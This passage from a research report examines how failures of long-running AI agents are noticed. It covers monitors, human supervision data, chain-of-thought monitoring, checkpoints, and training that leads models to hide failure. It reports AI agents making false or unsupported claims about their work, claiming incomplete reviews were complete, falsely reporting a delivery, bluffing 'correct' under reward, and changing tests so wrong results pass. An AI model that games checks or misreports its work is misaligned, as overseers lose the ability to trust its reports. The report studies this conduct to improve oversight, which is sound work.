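
Li and colleagues found that, on web searches, letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low worked better than making it stop and reconsider during the run. The two methods took about the same number of steps. Restarting is sensible for a search, which changes nothing in the outside world, but an agent that sends refunds may already have sent a wrong one by the time it finishes.

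### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a monitor flags half of the runs that will fail and 5% of the runs that will succeed. How reliable its alarms are depends on how often the agent fails, as the table shows for 1,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
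| 0.2% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

A monitor that is quite reliable with a poor agent becomes nearly useless with an excellent one. FailFast's results show the beginning of this trend. At the 5% setting, 88% of its alarms were correct for the agent that failed about half the time, compared with 70% to 76% for the two that failed about a third of the time.

A low share of correct alarms is acceptable if alarms are quick to check and the failures do serious damage. If an alarm only pauses the billing agent for ten minutes while an engineer looks at its plan, five false alarms for every real one may be acceptable when the real one stops the agent from corrupting the customer database. But if every alarm ends the run, the same monitor would throw away 49 good fixes to stop 10 bad ones.

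False alarms also add up over a long run. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check would stop 18% of successful runs over 20 checks, if the checks were independent. The total depends on whether the checks raise false alarms on the same runs. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, Ruan and colleagues point out, together they could let through between 96% and 98%. They therefore set their thresholds by simulating all the checks together.

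Liang and colleagues also accounted for all the checks in a run when they set StopLoss's threshold, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the actual rate was 1.0% on the Verified tasks and 27.8% on the Pro tasks, so a threshold that suits one kind of work can raise far too many false alarms on another. Successful runs on the Pro tasks were longer, which gave StopLoss more chances to raise a false alarm, and the work itself was different.

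A company checking a monitor's threshold on new work needs at least 149 successful runs to be 95% confident that the monitor lets at least 98% of successful runs finish, according to the calculation Ruan and colleagues use. For a target of 99%, it needs at least 299. Both numbers assume that the monitor stops none of the test runs by mistake.

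## Can people notice a breakdown while it is happening?

Somebody still has to decide what to do when an automatic monitor raises an alarm, and many agents have no monitor except the person who gave them the job. That person may have information the agent lacks, such as that the tax rules changed in March. But people have limited time to follow a run, and the signs of trouble are often easy to miss.

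### What a supervisor can see

Someone who supervises the billing agent can read why it suspects the rounding function and see its edits and test results. The agent can also stop and ask a question.

The main difficulty is the amount of text a person would have to read. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the record of a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and that most of it is unrelated to any particular failure.

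Many people therefore look only at the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, argues that checking only the result can't reliably catch an agent's errors and that people have to supervise agents while they work. The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most field data, covering late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions.

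Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more corrections. The data don't show how many errors users missed, so we can't tell which method works better.

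The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. On Anthropic's public API, where other companies run their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it; it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and also to clarify a vague request (13%), get passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). In each case, the agent had detected that it lacked something it needed. An agent that is confident but wrong about the rounding function has no reason to ask, so the absence of questions is weak evidence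 that the run is going well.

People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

Other companies let agents take fewer steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

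### More work than reviewers can read

In software companies, a colleague traditionally reviews each proposed change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

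| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did at least as much work as before, but there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier. Based on these percentages, the number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

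The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure can miss defects. Developers can reverse a bad change only after somebody notices the problem, so unnoticed failures would hardly affect the share.

Human review also seems less thorough elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, and suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention. But comments per line would also fall if AI made changes longer.

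An AI system needs less human review if it gives people better clues about which of its answers to check, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### How well people find errors

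More time alone would not solve the problem, because people also miss errors in work they have examined. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six short functions with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's first version was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

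Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, a billing function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this fault. A better test is to enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this fault, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

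Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, people will be less alert when they supervise agents that rarely fail.

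These participants judged finished code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent while it worked. The agent used a web browser and displayed its plan, actions and screenshots. Each person supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

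Experts also miss many errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who caught which errors in three experiments run by a human and a team of AI agents. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialised agents made. The true shares are probably lower, since errors that everyone missed could not be recorded.

### When written reasoning helps

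An agent's written reasoning can reveal a problem before its actions do. The billing agent writes at step 7 that it suspects the rounding function, but it doesn't edit the function until well into the run.

Another argument is that hard tasks force models to write such things down, where people can see them. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do in long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring this written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

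Some results fit the argument. On the chains of equivalent statements described earlier, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 did without written reasoning, though other differences between the two models could also explain the gap. Even if a model must write something, the text could be incomplete or hard to follow.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured both of these problems in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model score written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on hard tests. The models were tested under normal conditions, so the scores don't show what a model would write if it were trying to evade a monitor.

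But reasoning can be legible and complete without revealing a mistake. If the billing agent gives up and writes that it will change the test so that the wrong tax passes, a reader can object without knowing anything about tax. Suppose instead that the agent mistakenly concludes that rounding explains the wrong totals, and writes out clear reasoning from there. A reader who doesn't know the real cause will probably be convinced, because following the complete reasoning leads to the same wrong answer. Most of the breakdowns in this report's puzzles and software bugs are of this second kind, in which the model has not detected its own mistake.

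A second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that seeing an agent's process can make a wrong answer more convincing. Twelve people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. But the three summaries were used with different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

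The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the old interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

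Plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit in a larger experiment either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions written by a model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

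Written reasoning is therefore most useful when it contains a claim the supervisor can check against other information, without having to judge whether the rest of the reasoning sounds sensible. An engineer who tested the rounding function last week can stop the billing agent at step 7. Someone who reads that the aquarium price is an estimate can look up the actual price.

### Finding the decisive error afterward

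Mistakes are hard to identify even after a run has ended and everyone knows it failed. Huo and colleagues point out that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. By then, many other decisions depend on it.

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step responsible for a failure. An early benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best single model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4, identified the exact step in 39% of runs by the generated teams and 19% of runs by the hand-designed ones. *FALAT*'s method, which tracks how steps depend on each other, raised these figures to 46% and 29%.

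Part of the difficulty came from the benchmark, which records what the agents wrote but not what they were responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this missing information makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and tested how much each kind of information helps an AI investigator.

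| Information available | Names the right agent or component | Names the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, with the correct answer to the task | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record, with the correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record and correct answer, plus the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |
| Complete record, without the correct answer | 59% | 26% |

The last row is closest to the situation of a live supervisor, who doesn't have the correct answer and can't see the rest of the run. But a supervisor only needs to notice that something is wrong and can find the exact step later.

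Human experts don't always agree on the step either. Before they discussed their answers, the experts who labelled these runs had an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is about what should count as the decisive error. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the fact-checking agent because the run could have recovered until then. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, accepts more than one answer for some runs, according to *DeFA* (2026).

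### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a test that an intermediate result has to pass before the run continues. It can expose an error that nobody would notice by reading. For example, when the billing agent first names the rounding function as a possible cause, a checkpoint could require it to calculate the tax on an invoice that needs no rounding. If the tax is still wrong, rounding can't be the whole explanation, and the test has exposed at step 8 a mistake that would otherwise have gone undetected.

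A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and faces a checkpoint after every ten steps. If the checkpoint finds an error, the agent goes back to the last saved state and repeats those ten steps. A stretch of ten steps is right with probability *a* = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If checkpoints miss a share *m* of faulty stretches, the chance that a stretch is right when the agent moves on is

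*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*)

Multiplying this chance by itself once for every stretch gives the success rate of the whole run.

| Faulty stretches caught by each checkpoint | Success on 50 steps | Success on 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 5% |
| 50% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 73% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

With perfect checkpoints, a 300-step task takes about 332 steps on average, including repeats. If the only test came at the end and every failure meant starting again, it would take about 6,100. A supervisor who looked only at failed checkpoints would review about three. The calculation assumes that checkpoints raise no false alarms and that an agent's earlier failures don't affect its chance of success on the next attempt. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, a checkpoint can stop it, but the task still won't get done.

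Several results indirectly support the idea that checkpoints help. In Serval's ledger experiment, reminders of the correct record number quickly repaired the sabotaged runs. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily recognised faults that made the checks fail, although a comment next to the failed checks also pointed out the problem. In the X-ray experiments, the human often found problems by looking at plots of the results so far. None of these studies compared long agent runs with and without checkpoints, so they don't show how much checkpoints would help in ordinary work.

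A checkpoint can also falsely reassure people, because it catches only the errors it tests for. One participant who missed a silent fault said the code must be correct because the checks had passed. The agents that left their shelter without a lock once its counter was full may have made a similar mistake.

Who writes the test also matters. An agent that misunderstands refunds may build the same mistake into its test, and the programmers who judged incorrect assertions did no better than chance. The billing company would do better to use tests from outside the run. For example, it could have the agent's fix recalculate the tax on twenty old invoices that its accountants have already worked out, before work continues.

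## Does rewarding only results teach models to hide failure?

Supervisors would need fewer tests and checkpoints if agents reliably admitted their failures. Whether they do depends partly on their training. Developers commonly train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, which many consider the most reliable signal for such work, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a model only for the checked final result.

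### What the reward leaves open

One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A program checks each result and gives it 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The method subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. It makes the model more likely to write the attempts with positive scores and less likely to write those with negative ones.

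If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. An attempt that ends with "I could not find a solution" gets the same score as one that presents a wrong answer as correct, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer either ending.

The method may still discourage models from admitting failure. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. Models admit failure almost only in wrong answers, but they claim success in both.

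*EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent that had to deliver audio clips. In two runs, it tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. The agent apologised for the error in one run and said that it had delivered the clips in the other. In both runs it later got permission and delivered the clips properly, so both earned the full reward.

Agents in use often misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, although all the files would have fit in its context. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent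 claimed that its review was complete, and in most of the rest it did not mention that it had left files unopened.

Both Smyth and colleagues and *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggest that training may be partly to blame. The latter proposes that agents learn to treat a task as done well if their code runs. But tests of finished models can't show which part of their training caused the behaviour, so researchers have to train models themselves and see what changes.

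### Twenty repeats of the same training

Feng and colleagues did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. In one example, the numbers are 3, 5, 18 and 19 and the target is 10. One solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)). A model that fails to find a solution can end in three ways:

- **Disclosure.** It says that its search turned up no exact solution.
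- **Silent wrong answer.** It answers 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which is 22, and adds no comment.
- **False success.** It writes "Yes!", appears to verify its result, and gives an expression that equals 15.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports, so it already tended to admit failure. They then gave it 300 steps of outcome-only training and repeated that second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

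The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzle but differed greatly in honesty. On a fixed set of hard problems, they solved between 34% and 49%, and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Each of these disclosure rates is based on roughly 250 to 320 failed answers, so sampling error explains only a few percentage points of the difference. Skill and honesty were almost uncorrelated across the models (about −0.03).

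Average disclosure fell slightly, from 68% in the starting model to 63% after training. Ten of the trained models admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often. So the training did not consistently teach this model to hide failure, and whether it admitted failure more or less often afterward was a matter of chance.

False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures in these models. In 19 repeats with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share ranged from 2% to 59%.

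The researchers chose the 20 test problems because the starting model failed on them and said so. This could have exaggerated the spread, but disclosure varied just as widely on 80 other problems, from 12% to 88%. The instability also appeared in another small model, OLMo-2-1B, and on a task that required finding the shortest path through a grid. A few runs with Gemma and Phi models did not show as large a spread.

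### Rounding errors can change what a model admits

Changing the random seed affects many things at once, including the order of the problems, so Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations. Each training step uses 32 answers, which the computer can process one at a time, all together or in batches. These methods are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit of the sum.

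| Answers processed at once | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| 16 | 36.5% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 32.7% | 64.4% |

When the researchers repeated a run with the same grouping, they got exactly the same result all five times. The differences in the table therefore come from rounding errors that grew over 300 steps of training.

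Chance in the second half of training also affected the outcome. The researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in its later answers. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most were much narrower.

A developer who finds one model honest therefore can't assume the same recipe will produce another honest model. Comparing two recipes from one run each could be just as misleading.

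### Why a polite phrase can be more reliable than an admission

Admissions might be unstable because training specifically discourages admitting failure. To check this, Feng and colleagues trained models to end failed attempts with "Roses are red, violets are blue" instead of an admission. After outcome-only training, the share of failures with this line ranged from 10% to 91%, varying about as much as the share with real admissions. Another meaningless sentence, about a copper kettle, was more stable, at 59% to 94%.

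A further test used the phrase "Thanks for the question," which the reward ignored in both versions of the test. In one version, the initial training examples included the phrase half the time, and nothing in the prompt determined when. After outcome-only training, the models used it in 0% to 90% of answers. In the other version, every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the examples included the phrase only after marker A. This time, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly, and the other followed it more than 99% of the time.

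So a habit can survive training that doesn't reward it if a clear cue determines when it applies. Failure is a much less clear cue than a marker, because the model has to check its own answer to detect it.

Models may also have trouble admitting a failure, as well as discovering it. The researchers interrupted failed answers where an admission could begin. Inserting a message that the answer was wrong made little difference, but supplying the first two words of an admission raised the share of admissions by 14 percentage points. They caution that a model may treat an inserted message differently from an error it has found itself, so the test can't show whether models that didn't admit their mistakes had noticed them.

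GRPO's bias against admitting failure was also hard to confirm. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from the negative score raised disclosure by 19 points. Larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs each, showed no clear effect on average disclosure and no reduction in its spread.

### Holding failed answers close to the starting model

Feng and colleagues then tried to make disclosure more consistent without rewarding it. They added a penalty whenever the model drifted from its starting version on a failed, properly formatted answer. For each token in such an answer, the penalty is proportional to

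e^*d* − *d* − 1

where *d* is the logarithm of the token's probability under the starting model minus the logarithm of its probability under the current one. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can still change how it solves problems.

On Countdown, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of disclosure across the 20 small models from 19 points to 9, but it also lowered the share of problems they solved by 6 percentage points. On the shortest-path task, the spread fell by about 70% and the share of problems solved fell by 8 points. Part of the drop in standard deviation on Countdown came from slower learning. When the researchers compared models at about the same level of skill, the standard deviation was 14 points without the penalty and 9 with it.

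The 7-billion-parameter model did better in every respect. The spread fell by about two-thirds, and the share of problems solved rose by 7 points. Among failures, admissions rose from 52% to 84% and silent wrong answers fell from 21% to 2%. False claims of success were harder to remove, falling from 27% to 14%.

These figures also complicate the finding that average disclosure barely falls. The penalty can only hold a model near its starting behaviour, so the large gain suggests outcome-only training had made the larger model much less honest. Three of the small models also lost nearly all their disclosure, by the main measure, when the researchers doubled the training length. Perhaps disclosure falls in most runs, but at different speeds. Three runs are too few to tell, and five of the larger models still ranged from 0% to 92% disclosure after the same extended training.

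The penalty doesn't require anyone to define a good admission, unlike training that rewards a model for confessing. But it also preserves the starting model's bad habits, so it won't make the model honest if it already presented wrong answers as correct before this training.

### When a false claim earns a reward

In Countdown, a false claim of success earns nothing extra because the program checks the answer. Other checks are less complete. If the billing company's tests don't cover credit notes, an agent can leave credit notes wrong, report the bug fixed, and still get the full reward. *The Verification Horizon* points out that each such false pass reinforces the wrong behaviour.

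*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of its tasks, a model has to judge whether a short Python function is correct. For example, one function is supposed to compute the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the step by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. The model can call it buggy and give a counterexample, which is an input that exposes the error. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the function returns 7. A program can confirm that a counterexample works, but no number of passed tests can prove that a function is correct.

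The reward works like this:

- "Correct" earns *b*, whether or not it is true.
- "Buggy" earns *r* if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

Calling a buggy function correct is therefore a bluff that always earns *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the model's counterexample works when it tries to give one. Suppose that the model gives *n* answers about a buggy function, of which *k* are bluffs. The expected average reward is

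(*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*) / *n*

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves an expected score of

- ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*) for a bluff
- (*k*/*n*) × (*pr* − *b*) for an honest attempt.

When a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, training favours the bluffs if *b* is greater than *pr*. As a first approximation, the model keeps making honest attempts if *pr* is greater than *b*. For a coding model with 3 billion parameters, *p* was 0.735, so *r* must be more than 1.36 times *b* for honest attempts to continue.

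The necessary reward rises quickly as tasks get harder. If a model finds a working counterexample only one time in ten, *r* has to be more than ten times *b*. A fixed reward can therefore favour honesty on easy bugs but bluffing on hard ones, where a supervisor most needs an honest report.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition on two coding models, four versions of a logic model and a model that answers school mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it could bluff. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. Each row of the table shows one run of the 3-billion-parameter coding model, with results after 100 steps.

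| *pr*/*b* | Lowest share of buggy functions called buggy during training | Buggy functions called buggy at the end | Correct functions called correct at the end | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% | 69% |

### The early dip

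At a ratio of 1.25, the condition favours honesty, yet the model stopped reporting almost all bugs before it began to recover. This happened because the other half of the training set consists of correct functions, where answering "correct" earns *b* and answering "buggy" earns nothing. The model therefore learned to answer "correct" more often, and early in training it did so on buggy functions too.

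To make honesty rise from the first step, the ratio has to exceed 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of this pull. For the code task,

κ = *s* × *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ

*W*ₒ and *W*ₜ measure how undecided the model still is about the correct and the buggy functions, respectively. *s* measures how far an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to how far an update on buggy functions moves it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, *s* was 0.89 and *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. *p* in this condition counts only the functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and the model was slightly less successful on those. With that adjustment, *pr*/*b* had to be about 2.1 to avoid a dip.

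The pull weakens as training continues. Once the model labels a correct function as correct in all eight attempts, every attempt earns the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *W*ₒ then shrinks towards zero, and the simpler condition that *pr*/*b* must exceed 1 applies again.

Bottman and Oblomkov checked this explanation by removing the correct functions from training. At the same ratio of 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But after 30 steps it called every function buggy, including the correct ones.

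### A race between skill and bluffing

A run slightly below the threshold can also recover, because *p* changes during training. The checker rewards only evidence that works, so the model gets better at producing it, but bluffs get more reward and replace honest attempts. If *p* rises above *b*/*r* while the model still makes enough honest attempts, they become common again. The run doesn't recover if honest attempts stop first, because the model then has none to learn from.

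The researchers studied this race on a logic task, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The model earns a reward of *b* for answering "It follows", even without a valid proof, and *r* for answering "It doesn't follow" if it correctly lists everything that does follow.

For comparison, they replaced the checker with a random reward. The model received *r* with a probability equal to its starting success rate, regardless of the evidence. The two rewards were equal on average at the start, but the model could not increase its average random reward by improving.

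At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. With the checker, the model's success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, above the 81% it needed. At a ratio of 0.80, it would have needed about 97%, and honesty collapsed in every run.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a mathematical model of the race. For a harder version of the task, at a ratio of 0.92, they used it to predict that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered in that time. They ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended near zero. Three runs are a small test, but the researchers recorded the prediction before the runs had finished.

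### Paying too much for honesty

Raising *r* further creates the opposite error, because training the model to call buggy functions buggy also makes it more likely to call correct ones buggy. From measurements taken before training, the researchers calculated that this effect would outweigh the opposing effect of training on correct functions at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 3, the 3-billion-parameter model called only 45% of correct functions correct, down from 80%. A second coding model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 74% to 52%.

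Someone who tested these models only on buggy functions would choose the highest ratio, because it makes the model look most honest. The averages in the table are best at a ratio of 2. On code, only a narrow range of ratios avoids both problems, because the dip disappears only above about 2.1 and false bug reports begin to spread at about 2.2.

The researchers propose a schedule they call "generous, then cut". Training starts with a high reward for verified evidence. The developer lowers the reward once the model is skilled enough that *pr*/*b* would stay above 1 after the cut.

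On the harder logic task, the first phase rewarded only valid evidence and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then set *r* to 1.39 times *b*, which made *pr*/*b* 1.07 for the improved model, compared with the 0.92 it would have been for the original. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and finished between 78% and 82% honest. The original model, trained at the lower reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honest before its partial recovery.

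This is promising, but they tested the schedule only on the logic task, where false accusations were hardly a problem. On code, the generous phase might teach the model to call correct functions buggy.

### The truth inside a bluffing model

A model that calls everything correct may have lost the ability to recognise errors, or it may have stopped reporting them. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to predict, from the logic model's activations before reinforcement learning, whether a statement followed from the rules. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

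The probe still distinguished true cases from false ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this score, because the cases came in nearly identical pairs that differed by one condition in one rule. The collapsed models still contained the relevant information, even though it no longer appeared in their outputs.

However, the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it labelled between 55% and 98% of the false cases as true, much as the models did. A developer who used such a probe as a monitor would have to reset the cutoff after training, using cases with known answers. That is possible for a logic puzzle but much harder for a question like whether the billing bug is fixed.

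### From small models to large ones

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, and each row of the code table comes from a single run. The 1.36 threshold depends on one model's success rate, and the limits of about 2.1 and 2.2 depend on how strongly that model's verdicts influence each other. A larger model could keep its verdicts on correct and buggy functions more separate, which would reduce both the dip and the false accusations.

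Feng and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but they also trained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times with a prompt that asked it to report failure. Its disclosure rate also varied widely across these runs, but the share of problems it solved varied too, from 30% to 62%, so it is less clear that honesty is especially unstable at this size.

Leading models are much larger and learn from many kinds of reward, so neither study can show why they misreport their work. In the file reviews, however, Smyth and colleagues found that each of the 12 models gave a misleading account of at least 59% of its incomplete reviews. If disclosure were purely a matter of luck, some models should have admitted most of theirs. The result hints at a shared tendency to claim success, which could come from rewards for false claims or from the examples the models learned from before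 reinforcement learning.

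## Which training objectives make failures easier to notice?

Since outcome-only training doesn't reward admitting failure, researchers have tried to encourage honesty by deducting points for wrong answers, rewarding accurate statements of confidence, or rewarding a separate report on the work. These objectives work best when the model has some sign that it failed, and much less well when it has made a mistake without noticing, which is the usual situation when reasoning breaks down.

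### Taking points off for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are tested like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a guess might earn marks and a blank earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, so developers who aim for high scores end up favouring the model that guesses.

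Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold *t* and score its answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

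The same scores could serve as a training reward. Suppose the billing agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Two fixes are right, four are wrong, and two attempts end with "I could not find the cause". With a 75% threshold, the average reward is (2 − 12)/8, or −1.25. After GRPO subtracts this average, each admission scores +1.25 and each wrong fix −1.75, so training favours admissions over wrong fixes. Under outcome-only training, both would score −0.25. Training with the penalty still discourages giving up on easy bugs. If seven of eight attempts succeed and the other ends in an admission, the admission scores −0.875.

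Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because a risk that is acceptable in a first draft may be unacceptable in a medical answer. They also want established tests such as SWE-bench to adopt these scores, since a few specialised honesty tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not train a model this way.

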